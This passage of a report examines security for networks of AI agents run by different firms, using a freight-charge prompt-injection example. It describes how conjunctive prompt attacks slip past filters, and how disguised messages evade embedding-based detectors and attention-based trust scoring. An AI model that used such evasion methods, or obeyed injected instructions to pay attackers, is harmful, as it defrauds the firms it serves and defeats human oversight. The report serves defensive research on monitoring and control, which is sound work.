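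A central authority is not enough if it admits everyone. Moltbook controlled its own registration, but Wiz found that one person could have registered millions of agents with a simple program. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". This ratio doesn't measure how many of the agents acted on their own, but it means that a large majority in a Moltbook vote could represent very few people.

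To prevent this, an authority has to tie each identity to something hard to obtain twice, such as a company registration, and even then one owner may control several companies. Systems that aim to avoid central trust face the same task. BlockA2A, for example, relies on an outside service to verify each existing identity it brings in and on a committee to look for duplicates.

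## Why separate local defences leave gaps

The restaurant group can depend less on central components by protecting each agent separately. It might put a filter in front of the purchasing agent and cap what the payment agent can spend, while the mill and the haulier protect their own software. Each firm can do this without asking the others, and no single break-in disables every protection. But each protection covers only part of the route an attack can take, so an attack may succeed without defeating any of them.

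Local defences leave gaps even when one organisation controls all the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) examines such systems and concludes that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". One agent can build on another's mistake, and agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.

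### Valid steps that add up to an attack

A local defence usually blocks one step of an attack. Yang and colleagues point out that this protects the system only if the attacker has no other way to reach the same result. If the purchasing agent rejects payment instructions in the haulier's reports, a false account number may still reach it through the shared supplier notes, or through the mill's agent, which got the number from the haulier's agent.

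Each additional route gives an attacker another chance to get through. If a defence stops 95% of attacks on any one route and an attacker tries ten routes, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent. Adding checks along the same route helps the defender. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but independence is unlikely if all three run on the same model.

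Yang and colleagues suggest describing any defence by the attack path it should block, what it can observe, when it can step in, what it relies on being trustworthy, and what it can repair. A filter on the haulier's reports, for example, can examine a report but not the web page the report drew on. It can block today's report but not a note the purchasing agent saved yesterday.

Filters that check each prompt or agent separately can miss an attack that is split between them. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested an attack that combines a phrase in the user's request with a hidden addition to one remote agent's instructions. The harm follows only when the system routes the phrase to that agent, and either element alone rarely had any effect. Several widely used filters, including versions of Llama Guard, failed to stop the attack reliably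 because each element looks harmless on its own. The attack requires someone to have already tampered with an agent's instructions, but another firm would have trouble detecting this because A2A agents don't show their instructions to one another.

### Safeguards in agent frameworks

In 2025 Zou and colleagues listed the safeguards in seven frameworks and protocols for building groups of agents. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, agents exchanged structured documents, and each received those relevant to its role. AutoGen offered an agent that checked code, and let a person approve steps. Camel relied on prompts that told agents to stay in their roles. LangGraph could pause for human input, and Google's Agent Development Kit filtered content and ran code in an isolated environment.

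Zou and colleagues object that all of these depend too much on prompts, cannot trace messages cryptographically, and cannot manage access across firms. The first objection is too broad, because an isolated environment restricts a program whatever the prompts contain. The other two are fairer, although ANP, one of the protocols they list, does use decentralised identifiers and encryption.

Their entry for AutoGen describes a product that Microsoft has since replaced. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, AutoGen still gets security fixes but no new features. Microsoft (2026) names Microsoft Agent Framework as the successor, and the company now lists it as a production framework that supports human involvement in workflows.

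By default, however, agents built on the new framework can use all their tools without anyone's approval. In its safety guidance, Microsoft tells developers to require approval for risky actions such as purchases, to check every value that a model passes to a tool, and to set their own limits on message length and request rates. It classes user text, model output and tool results as untrusted. A system built this way would be fairly well protected, but the framework leaves most of these measures to the developer.

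Newer additions enforce rules in code. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, which labels every piece of content by whether it is trusted and whether it is private. The labels follow the content through tool calls, and ordinary software checks them before a sensitive tool runs. In the freight-charge attack, the account number would inherit an untrusted label from the haulier's report, and a suitable rule could block the payment even if the model had accepted the false notice as genuine. Microsoft describes FIDES as experimental and offers it only for Python. A separate Microsoft toolkit (2026) adds fixed policies, agent identities and isolated execution. Within one firm, these additions address much of the criticism from Zou and colleagues, but a label has no effect at the mill unless the mill's software reads and enforces it.

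The entry for MetaGPT probably still holds, since its project page describes the same role-based design and lists no announcement after February 2025. Sorting messages by role does not protect against an attacker who can take over the program that does the sorting. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Foundation Agents MetaGPT actionoutput_str_to_mapping Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders run their own programs on a MetaGPT installation without logging in. The initiative, which reports software flaws to their makers, contacted the developers in September 2025 and published the flaw in January 2026, giving restricted access to the software as the only useful remedy. *CVE-2026-19060* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records a less serious flaw and notes that the developers did not respond to an early warning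 about it.

### Detectors that compare meaning

An attacker can evade a filter for suspicious words by rewording the message, so several research groups compare meanings instead. A separate model converts each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector looks for messages whose embeddings are far from the rest. G-Safeguard (2025) puts each message in context by combining its embedding with those of connected agents, and cuts off agents whose messages look abnormal. GUARDIAN (2025) tracks the conversation from round to round and flags messages that its model of the exchange cannot reproduce well.

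These detectors did well in their own tests. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue that the tests were too easy because the hostile agents wrote in a pushy style, unlike the honest ones. A detector trained on such examples can classify them all correctly even if it draws its boundary far from the honest messages, but it will then accept any message that falls between the honest ones and that boundary.

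The proof is short. Let *s*(*h*) be the score that the detector gives to an embedding *h*, and suppose it accepts any message that scores zero or more. Every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance. A hostile message at distance *d* from an honest one then scores at least

γ − *Ld*,

so the detector is certain to accept it if *d* is at most γ/*L*. With γ = 2 and *L* = 0.5, for instance, any message within four units of an honest one gets through. Training on obvious attacks can produce a large γ, and so a wide zone.

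This doesn't prove that a harmful message can fit inside the zone, so Zhang and colleagues tested three disguised attacks. One shifted the discussion a little in each round, another hid a short instruction in otherwise honest text, and the third stirred up disagreement so that the honest messages spread out. Messages with hidden instructions lay 0.156 from honest ones on average, compared with 0.236 for hostile messages in the obvious attack. Honest messages that supported different answers were 0.162 apart, so a detector strict enough to remove the messages with hidden instructions would tend to remove honest dissent too.

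The table shows how often groups built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered multiple-choice questions correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Obvious attack | Disguised attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 21% | 39% |
| G-Safeguard | 68% | 42% | 39% |
| GUARDIAN | 67% | 34% | 33% |
| Confidence scores | 68% | 62% | 53% |

With no defence, the disguised attacks did less damage than the obvious one. But the detectors no longer helped against them, and GUARDIAN made the results worse. The outcome also depended on the model and the task. On school mathematics with another small model, Qwen3 4B, G-Safeguard raised accuracy under the disguised attacks from 81% to 89%. On reasoning puzzles with Llama, it lowered accuracy from 38% to 23%.

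The last row of the table shows Zhang and colleagues' own alternative. They score each message by its most uncertain tokens, where the model spreads its probability over many possible choices, then drop or discount messages with low confidence. Against the disguised attacks, confidence separated hostile from honest messages in the first round with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for embeddings (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). If the suspicious messages were not removed, the scores fell to 0.55 and 0.50 by the third round, because honest agents had started to repeat what they had read. This happened faster in densely connected groups. Attacks succeeded in 16% of cases when each possible link had a 10% chance of existing, and in 48% when every agent could reach every other.

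In the purchasing example, the haulier's computers produce the token probabilities, so the restaurant group would have to trust the haulier to report them accurately. The tested attacks were also designed to evade only detectors that compare embeddings. An attacker who also aimed to sound confident might evade detection more often.

### Trust scores from a model's attention

If a defender reads a message with its own model, it needs nothing else from the sender. *To trust or not to trust* describes one such method, A-Trust. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that determine how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. The researchers found that untrustworthy messages tend to draw more attention than sound ones, and that different heads react to different faults.

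A-Trust checks messages for six qualities of trustworthiness: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, lack of bias, clarity and good writing. The accompanying dataset contains more than 20,000 messages that are either sound or deficient in exactly one of these. Llama 3.1 8B reads each message, and the software calculates the average attention that the message receives at each of 32 head positions. Six simple classifiers turn these 32 numbers into a probability for each fault. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system withholds the message.

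In small groups of agents, A-Trust caught 77 to 90% of the messages from four kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 7 to 10% of ordinary ones. A model asked directly to rate the same six qualities caught only 50 to 68% and took about 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 for A-Trust. In one test, agents that could all talk to each other answered physics questions while an attacker rewrote messages to make them refuse. The attack succeeded in 95% of cases without A-Trust and in 24% with it. Zhang and colleagues used different attacks, so these figures can't establish whether attention or confidence is the better signal.

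A-Trust is weakest at detecting factual errors. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 91% of messages with a factual error but also 33% of those without one, so the researchers pass doubtful cases to a second model that can use Google Search. This is a serious gap for the purchasing agent, because a well-written false report of an unpaid freight charge would be clear, relevant and consistent, and wrong only on the facts. A web search might even lead the second model to the attacker's notice.

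The system also tracks each agent and removes it if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries exceeded a threshold. In the tests, this removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But an agent could stay in the group if it lied in three-quarters of its messages, or if it behaved well for a year and then lied about a single bank account.

The researchers discuss attackers who know about the system but did not test the system against any. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to tune messages against the trust scores, because outsiders cannot access the scoring system. This seems optimistic, since Llama 3.1 8B is public and the researchers released their dataset and code.

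### Four defences in one test system

Paul and Nandy combined four defences, which is closer to what a careful firm would do. In their test system, an orchestrator directed five specialist agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and final output. They identified 14 attack routes: three through user input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents, and three through the orchestrator's management of the work. Every agent's prompt included guardrails against unauthorised requests, but attacks could still push four of the six agents outside their roles.

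The four defences work as follows:

- With signed messages, each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it.
- Boundary checks test the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and a classifier looks for instructions in what should be data.
- A gateway outside the models limits each agent to the tools that its role requires.
- Anomaly detection uses a separate agent to watch who sends messages to whom and flag departures from the expected workflow.

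The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each defence alone and with all four.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
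| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the combination reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But the figures in the bottom row average about 3.2% over the 14 routes, and some percentages don't match a whole number of successes in 50 trials per route. These discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion that the combination helped a great deal.

It is less clear why some of the defences worked as they did. Signing shouldn't stop a deceived agent, because the agent would put its own valid signature on a false message. The fall from 31% to 2.8% makes more sense if the hostile messages in the test lacked a genuine agent's signature, or if the record of contributors exposed them. The boundary checks cover every message between agents but had no effect on attacks through those messages. Agents routinely give each other legitimate instructions,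 so the classifier may have had little basis for distinguishing hostile ones.

Limiting tools by role stopped every attempt to use a tool an agent wasn't supposed to have. But with this defence alone, attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, because an agent can do harm with the tools it needs. The purchasing agent, for example, could pay a false freight charge while acting within its role.

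The defences also probably missed some of the same attacks. On the orchestrator routes, all four together let through 3.4% of attacks, only slightly fewer than anomaly detection alone. If their failures had been independent, about 1.3% would have got through.

The extra checks added less than a quarter of a second to a task of nearly five seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem. The classifier in the boundary checks wrongly flags 2.3% of messages. At the 15 messages per task assumed in the timing test, about 29% of ordinary tasks would set off at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

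These results come from one test system with one owner, so they are a limited guide to other settings. The anomaly detector relies on a plan of which agents normally message which others, and an open market has no such plan. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to leading defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. They expect signatures and tool limits to be harder to get around than filters, which seems reasonable, but they did not test this with an adaptive attacker.

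### Tracing an attack across firms

A single operator that names all the agents and stores all the logs can fairly easily record who contributed to a message. But suppose the restaurant group has traced the false account number to a report from the haulier. The haulier's log may identify the agent that wrote the report by an internal name and the restaurant group by a customer number. If the haulier replaced the agent last week, the same name may now refer to different software. Investigators would then have to match the records by time and content, which is difficult if the agent reworded the notice or handled several deliveries in the same minute.

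Zou and colleagues attribute such problems to mismatched security standards, which make it hard to verify an agent's identity or who wrote a piece of data. TLS and OAuth don't record who wrote the data, so a filter that recognises a malicious instruction can't reliably determine its origin. The purchasing agent might block one false report while the notice that caused it stays on the website, and the next haulier to read the notice would send another.

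Even complete logs may not establish what caused what. They might show that the shipping agent read a page, the purchasing agent saved a note and the payment agent made a payment, but not that the page led to the note or the note to the payment. Yang and colleagues recommend recording these dependencies as a graph and testing them, for example by repeating the run without the suspected message. The restaurant group could do this with its own agents, but it can't rerun the haulier's.

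### What remains after the attack stops

Blocking an attacker doesn't undo what the attack has already changed. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish *containment*, which stops an attack from spreading, from *recovery*, which restores the system. After the restaurant group disconnects the haulier's agent, the false account number may remain in the purchasing agent's notes and plans, and in the memory of a temporary agent it created. The payment agent may also still hold an approval for the charge.

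To recover, the group has to find these leftovers, withdraw the permissions, correct the stored information and check that the system works properly. It should stop the temporary agent before correcting the notes, because otherwise that agent may write the false number back. Restoring a backup from before the attack would remove the number, but it would also erase every genuine order since then and would not recover money already paid.

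Even a good detector misses some messages. If A-Trust catches 85% of a hostile agent's messages and the system removes the agent after 20, about three will have got through. Removing the agent does not correct the notes and plans that other agents have based on those three.

Defences that act before a message arrives can prevent some of the damage. Yang and colleagues give the example of SAIGuard, which predicts how a message would change the system and can block it. They also found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment, so firms have little evidence about how well any recovery method works.

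### The audit of 44 evaluations

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 also tested a defence.

Thirteen works calculated their own attack success rates but counted different events. Suppose researchers attack a group of five agents ten times, and in six of the runs exactly one agent obeys the attacker. The success rate is 60% if they count runs and 12% if they count agents. Neither figure shows how far the attack spread in the other four runs before something stopped it. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the unit in the measure, as in "per-run success rate", and to report the stages of an attack separately when they make claims about its spread.

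Of the 21 works on attacks that could also harm a single agent, only six tested a single agent for comparison. Paul and Nandy also report no run in which one agent held all the tools, so their figures can't show how much of the 31.2% came from dividing the work among six agents.

Many of the works are also hard to build on. Only 18 of the 44 state exactly how many agents took part, and 32 identify the model. Twenty record the full sequence of events, but only one of those reconstructs which event depended on which. Some benchmarks let other researchers add attacks or defences, but they use different formats, so moving an attack from one benchmark to another takes extra programming. This makes it harder to test a defence against attacks that its designers did not choose.

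Membership is the largest gap for an open market. Of the 44 works, 42 had fixed membership, and the other two let agents create a limited number of new agents under a single administrator. None therefore tested a market in which agents from unfamiliar firms join, gain trust, and later leave or lose access.

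## Signed identities, shared ledgers and limited delegation

In a market where unfamiliar agents come and go, a firm needs to check who runs an agent, what it may do and what it has done, without trusting the other firm's records. In 2025 Zou and colleagues designed BlockA2A to provide evidence that both firms can check. It depends on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend by agreement, so that no single operator can secretly change an old entry. In August 2026 the same group published a successor, InterSAGE, which does not need a blockchain.

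### How BlockA2A checks a message

Each agent in BlockA2A has a decentralised identifier (DID), which it controls with a cryptographic key. Suppose the mill's agent joins the system and later sends the purchasing agent an invoice:

1. The mill's agent creates a private key, a matching public key and a DID. It writes a document that lists its public key, address and capabilities, along with any limits on its use, such as working hours.
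2. It sends the DID and a *hash* of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, to a registry on the blockchain. The registry is a *smart contract*, a program that the blockchain's computers run. It records the hash, the time and whether the DID is still valid. The document itself stays off the blockchain.
3. The agent signs the invoice with its private key and attaches its DID.
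4. The purchasing agent looks up the DID, fetches the document and makes three checks. The document must match the recorded hash, the signature must match the public key in the document, and the document must give the sender permission for its request.

These checks would catch a relay that changed the account number on the invoice. The permission check is limited because the agent writes its own document. At registration, the smart contract verifies only that the DID has the right format and that nobody else is using it, so an impostor could register a new DID, give itself permission to send invoices and pass all three checks. Later changes to an agent's capabilities need signatures from several authorised parties. But, as with signed agent cards, somebody still has to tell the restaurant group which identifier belongs to the mill.

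### What the ledger and the contracts add

Storing whole conversations on a blockchain would be expensive, so BlockA2A records only hashes and short status notes there. When a task starts, the agent that requested it records a hash of the participants' DIDs, the task description and the time. When the task reaches a milestone such as delivery, each agent involved signs a statement confirming it. A program merges these signatures into one of fixed size, which a smart contract verifies before updating the task's status. For long documents, the ledger holds a hash and the location of a copy stored elsewhere.

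This would help settle the dispute over whether the restaurant group ordered 400 kilograms or 40. The mill could produce the order with the group's signature, and anyone could check it against the hash on the ledger. Most of the benefit comes from the signature, which would be good evidence even without a ledger. The ledger adds proof of timing, which matters if the group signed an order for 400 kilograms and later a correction to 40. Because the ledger holds only a hash, it can't restore a document that nobody has kept.

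BlockA2A can also certify where outside data came from. A separate service observes the download and signs a hash of the data. The agent can then prove a fact about the contents, such as that an amount exceeds 100 dollars, without revealing the rest. If the shipping agent had downloaded the false freight notice this way, the certificate would correctly show that the notice came from the freight website.

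Other smart contracts enforce rules. An access contract specifies a resource, an action and the conditions for allowing it. For example, the mill might let agents with the buyer role read its price list between nine and five, unless the threat level is high. If an agent meets the conditions, the contract issues a signed token with an expiry time, which the mill's server checks. A workflow contract controls the order of steps. It might hold an order back from production until two of three named agents have approved it, but it can't detect whether those agents have been deceived.

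### The Defense Orchestration Engine

BlockA2A also has a part that reacts to attacks, which Zou and colleagues call the Defense Orchestration Engine. It watches events on the ledger, looks for unusual patterns, and gives each agent a reputation score in which recent behaviour counts for more. It has three responses:

- **Flagging.** If an agent's reputation falls below a threshold, the engine collects records of its behaviour, marks it as suspicious and alerts the security team.
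- **Halting.** The engine compares the hash of incoming data with the hash on the ledger. If they differ, it stops the task.
- **Revoking.** If the detector signals a threat and the agent's activity log looks suspicious, the engine changes the access contracts so that the agent loses its permissions.

The hash comparison detects text that someone changed after its author recorded it, but it would not detect the haulier's false report, which arrives exactly as the shipping agent wrote it. Zou and colleagues also propose storing the hashes of valid prompts and checking incoming text against them. This could protect a fixed set of instructions, but most messages between agents are new. This check also can't track a malicious instruction that agents reword as they pass it on, because every rewording has a different hash.

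Like any central monitor that can block agents, the engine would be dangerous if an attacker controlled it. The design even lets anyone with an administrator credential permanently revoke a DID. The ledger would preserve evidence of such abuse but not prevent it.

### Ten attacks on paper and a stopwatch

Zou and colleagues conclude that BlockA2A neutralises four kinds of attack. They call their evaluation an empirical study, but they ran no attacks and instead explained how the engine would respond to ten attacks taken from earlier research.

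| Class | Attacks considered | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, self-copying prompts | Compare hashes, isolate the sender, trace the text to the first agent that signed it |
| Communication | Altered messages, false data, self-repeating blocking attacks | Check signatures and times, compare data with outside sources, limit message rates |
| Behaviour | Agents with harmful simulated personalities, agents misled into redundant work | Lower reputations, restrict risky actions, reconstruct decisions |
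| System design | Misinformation that exploits the topology, attacks that use delays to evade checks | Detect anomalies, share warnings across blockchains, add checkpoints |

There are therefore no success rates, false-alarm counts or comparisons with an undefended system. Some of the responses are convincing without a trial. Signatures, for example, should defeat an attacker who rewrites messages, unless the attacker also has the sender's key. Others are doubtful, such as the engine's response to blocking attacks. It is supposed to recognise them by their high message rate, but in the version that Zhou and colleagues tested, each blocked agent gave its useless answer on its normal turn.

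The researchers did measure speed, as an average over ten runs.

| Operation | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Record a new DID's hash | 27.9 |
| Sign a message, fetch the sender's document and verify the signature | 15.5 |
| Record the start of a task | 35.0 |
| Verify the merged signature and record a milestone | 64.0 |
| Issue an access token | 26.5 |
| Flag an agent | 135.0 |
| Halt a task | 87.0 |
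| Revoke permissions | 91.8 |

These delays are short compared with the seconds that a language model may take to answer. But everything ran on one server with a private test blockchain, and the figures leave out network delays. On a shared blockchain, many computers must exchange messages before accepting a new entry, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this could become a bottleneck. If accepting an entry took ten seconds, a hostile agent could keep its permissions for that long after the engine decided to revoke them. The last three rows also leave out the time needed to detect the attack, which could be much longer.

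### Why InterSAGE drops the blockchain

In the InterSAGE paper, Zou and colleagues say they abandoned the blockchain requirement because transactions were slow and cost money, and because every participant had to use a shared ledger. A bakery, for example, might reasonably refuse to join a blockchain to sell bread to one customer. The researchers still consider the ideas behind BlockA2A sound, and InterSAGE implements them with ordinary digital signatures and a registry, to which a firm can add a ledger.

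The registry, called the Global Agent Registry, issues each agent an identity card that combines answers to four questions:

- Who developed the agent? The developer has a signing key that the registry has enrolled.
- What code does it run? The card refers to a hash of the program.
- Who operates it? A person logs in through a service such as Google or GitHub.
- Where does it run? The registry records the organisation, the computing environment and the region.

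The registry signs the agent's DID, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever have. The private key stays in a separate component, the *kernel*, which signs for the agent without showing it the key.

The four-part card proves more about an agent than a TLS certificate does. An intruder who stole the mill operator's login could not get a card for different code under the usual developer's name without the developer's signature as well. However, many agents send their questions to a language model on another company's computers, and the hash of the agent's program stays the same when that company replaces the model. The registry also checks the code only when it issues the card, so if an intruder later swaps the program on the mill's server, the kernel there has to detect the change.

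#### Signed skill claims

InterSAGE replaces the unverified skill descriptions on A2A cards with *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements that one party makes about another. The author of a skill module signs a credential that lists the module, the permissions it needs and the DID of the agent that has it. For an outside tool, the tool's provider signs the credential.

A client considering an agent checks the issuer's signature on the credential and confirms that the credential is still valid, that it names that agent, and that the skill doesn't need more permissions than the agent's card allows. Because the credential must name the agent, an agent can't pass off a competitor's credential as its own.

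The rogue agent in the earlier example advertised tax expertise. A credential could prove that it has a certain tax module and the permissions to run it, but not that it gives good tax advice. The agent's owner could also write a worthless module and sign the credential for it, since the registry's endorsement of a skill is optional. Zou and colleagues' conclusion that an agent can't advertise capabilities it does not have is therefore too strong. AGNTCY, whose own identity software uses verifiable credentials, also distinguishes between verifying where a credential came from and deciding whether to trust its issuer.

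### Permissions that can only shrink

Two agents that want to work together first verify each other's cards. InterSAGE then limits what they can do in that session to

*S*_session = *S*_policy ∩ *S*_max(*A*) ∩ *S*_max(*B*),

where ∩ means "only what appears in all of these sets". *S*_max(*A*) and *S*_max(*B*) are the largest sets of permissions on the two agents' cards, and *S*_policy is what the agent receiving the request allows this particular partner.

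Let *A* be the purchasing agent and *B* the mill's agent:

- *S*_max(*A*) = {view prices, place order, change delivery, pay invoice}
- *S*_max(*B*) = {view prices, place order, change delivery, view customer records}
- *S*_policy = {view prices, place order, issue refund}

The only actions on both cards are viewing prices, placing orders and changing deliveries. The mill's policy does not let this customer change deliveries, so *S*_session = {view prices, place order}. The policy also mentions refunds, perhaps by mistake, but this has no effect because neither card includes them.

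The cards thus limit the damage from a careless policy, but they don't prevent all of it. If someone at the mill added "change delivery" to the policy by mistake, the session would include it, because both cards list it. Zou and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a misconfigured policy can never grant unauthorised capabilities.

The formula removes every permission that the requesting agent lacks, which prevents the simplest kind of confused deputy. But firms often use another agent because it can do something theirs can't. If the purchasing agent can't move money, its session with the payment agent can't include moving money either. The restaurant group would have to give the purchasing agent that permission, or define a narrower one, such as "request payment", and give it to both agents.

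Similar limits apply when an agent creates another. The new agent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's, its card can't outlast the parent's, and revoking the parent's card revokes those of all its descendants. The number of generations is also limited. The subset rule closes the gap in the rules by Cai and colleagues, which did not compare a new agent's access with its parent's. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that BlockA2A had no such rule for delegation.

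A new agent always belongs to the same organisation as its parent, so this kind of delegation can't cross from one firm to another. Suppose the restaurant group orders flour and the mill then asks the haulier to deliver it. The mill and the haulier open a new session, and its formula contains only their cards and the haulier's policy, so the limits the restaurant group set for the first session don't carry over. Permissions shrink within each session and each family of agents, but not necessarily as a request passes from firm to firm.

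### Logs linked by hashes

Each InterSAGE agent has its own log instead of a shared ledger like BlockA2A's. Every entry contains a hash of the previous one, and the kernel signs the result. If someone changes "400 kilograms" to "40" in an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. An intruder who controls the agent but not the kernel can't repair the chain, because that would require new signatures from the kernel.

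This protects the mill's log against an intruder better than it protects the restaurant group against a dishonest mill, because the mill owns the computer that its kernel runs on. InterSAGE has three levels of protection for the key. The strongest uses special hardware, while the weakest, which Zou and colleagues intend for development and testing, keeps the key in a file with restricted access. A mill that could get at its own key could rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

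On a shared ledger, other participants would hold the earlier hashes and could prove the change. Zou and colleagues therefore suggest that firms with stricter needs regularly send their latest hash to a public timestamping service or a blockchain. Trading partners could get some of the same protection by exchanging their latest hashes with each invoice.

### A genuine agent with a false belief

Suppose all four firms in the purchasing example adopt InterSAGE, and the shipping agent again reads the false notice about a release charge. The shipping agent's card is valid, and its kernel signs its report of the charge to the purchasing agent. The shipping agent has no permission to pay, so the session between these two agents can't allow payments. But the purchasing agent can still read the report. It accepts the report as true and opens a session with the payment agent, where payment is allowed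 because both agents hold that permission. The kernels sign the request and the confirmation, and the logs accurately record a payment to the attacker.

Zou and colleagues put such cases outside InterSAGE's scope. They describe an agent that misuses its permissions after a prompt injection as a failure of the language model, not of the protocol. This distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the freight-charge attack unsolved. A ledger doesn't solve it either. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), whose survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* favours the technology, write that a blockchain can't determine whether a model's reasoning is correct, retrieved information is true or a tool call is safe.

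The signed records would still make the attack easier to investigate. The restaurant group could prove which report contained the account number and which agent sent it. If the shipping agent's log included the page it had read, the haulier could trace the number to the freight website and warn its other customers.

Narrower permissions could also have prevented the payment. A permission to pay the mill's known account for one flour order would not cover the false charge, as a general permission to "pay invoices" does. AGNTCY proposes an authorisation of this kind, which would name the agent, the A2A task, the permitted action and the resource, and expire when the task ends. However, a genuine release charge would then also need a person's approval.

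### The parties that everyone still has to trust

InterSAGE's security argument holds only if the registry is honest, nobody has stolen its signing key and the kernels work correctly. An attacker with the registry's key could issue a valid card for a fake mill, and it would pass every later check. Zou and colleagues compare the registry to a certificate authority and acknowledge that a compromise would be catastrophic. Several organisations could run linked registries, or a registry could use a blockchain, but the firms would then need to agree on which registries to accept.

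BlockA2A still requires trust, but spreads it more widely. Its users must trust most of the ledger's computers, the outside services that confirm existing identities, and the bridges that carry records between blockchains. Neither design solves the Sybil problem, since somebody has to establish that two identities belong to two separate firms.

Zou and colleagues present both designs in position papers, and for InterSAGE they leave formal proofs, speed tests and trials against attackers to later work. A formal proof would probably have exposed a flaw in the published steps for verifying a partner. Each agent is supposed to prove that it is present by signing a new random number, but it signs a number that it chose itself. Someone with an old reply might therefore pass it off as new, unless another safeguard prevents this. The flaw looks easy to fix, usually by having each agent sign a number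 chosen by the other.

### Building on existing certificates

Other engineers think agents need few new inventions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), treats an agent as a *workload*, the industry's term for a running program that needs its own identity. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity services. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a participant's account, argues that the standards already exist and that the problem is "an assembly gap".

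Under the draft, the mill's identity system would give its agent an identifier in the WIMSE format. Many companies already identify their programs with SPIFFE, which is one version of this format. Before issuing a credential, the system examines evidence about the program and the computer it runs on. The agent then uses the credential to open a mutually authenticated TLS connection, and an OAuth token shows what the agent may do. If a gateway between the firms ends the TLS connection, the agent can sign individual messages instead.

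Credentials should expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless even if nobody revokes it. Kasselman and colleagues advise against long-lived keys that work for anyone who has them, as the keys from the Moltbook leak did. They also forbid giving the language model access to credentials. This keeps a prompt injection from extracting a credential, but the injection can still cause the model to make the surrounding software use one.

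Kasselman and colleagues allow, but do not require, an identity system to check the integrity and origin of software before issuing a credential, and to include further details in the credential. This makes the contrast smaller than Zou and colleagues suggest when they object that SPIFFE identifies only a running copy of a program and not its developer, code or operator. Kasselman and colleagues' approach also avoids a global registry, because each firm or group of firms can run its own issuer. An attacker who took over the mill's issuer could pose as the mill's agents but not as the haulier's. However, each firm has to decide which other issuers to accept.

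*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) applies X.509 certificates, which websites also use, to agents that create other agents. A certificate authority signs a template for each type of agent. The template lists the agent's maximum permissions, the types of agent it may create and how many of them can exist at once. In one example, an orchestrator's certificate lasts an hour, and the certificate of an agent it creates lasts 15 minutes. If the authority or its list of revoked certificates is unreachable, the system must refuse to create the new agent. This is safe, but an outage at the authority would hold up everyone's work.

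Trujillo also warns that standard certificate software never checks these permissions. If an agent that may only read data has a child agent with permission to change it, the software will still accept the chain of certificates as valid. A separate check therefore has to compare the parent's and child's permissions every time.

This warning also applies to InterSAGE. Zou and colleagues write that an agent could exceed its parent's permissions only if someone forged a signature. But a signature shows only that the signer approved a set of permissions. If a faulty registry signed a set larger than the parent's, the signature would be genuine, and only a client that compared the two sets itself would detect the error.

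### Adoption by late 2026

Standards bodies and protocol developers have taken up some parts of these designs, mostly those that resemble existing web security.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Verifiable credentials | The World Wide Web Consortium made version 2.0 a formal standard in May 2025 |
| Workload identities for agents | An IETF working group has adopted the draft, which is not yet a standard |
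| Signed agent cards and pauses for authorisation | Part of A2A version 1.0, with signing optional |
| Verifiable credentials that contain an A2A card | Available in AGNTCY's software |
| Client identities that a server looks up at a web address | Recommended in MCP's authorisation rules of July 2026, although the underlying IETF document is still a draft |
| X.509 templates for agents that create agents | An individual submission to the IETF |
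| Permission tied to one A2A task | Not standardised |
| InterSAGE's registry and four-part card | Described in a position paper |

By 9 September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The group will develop the text, which may still change a great deal before it becomes a standard.

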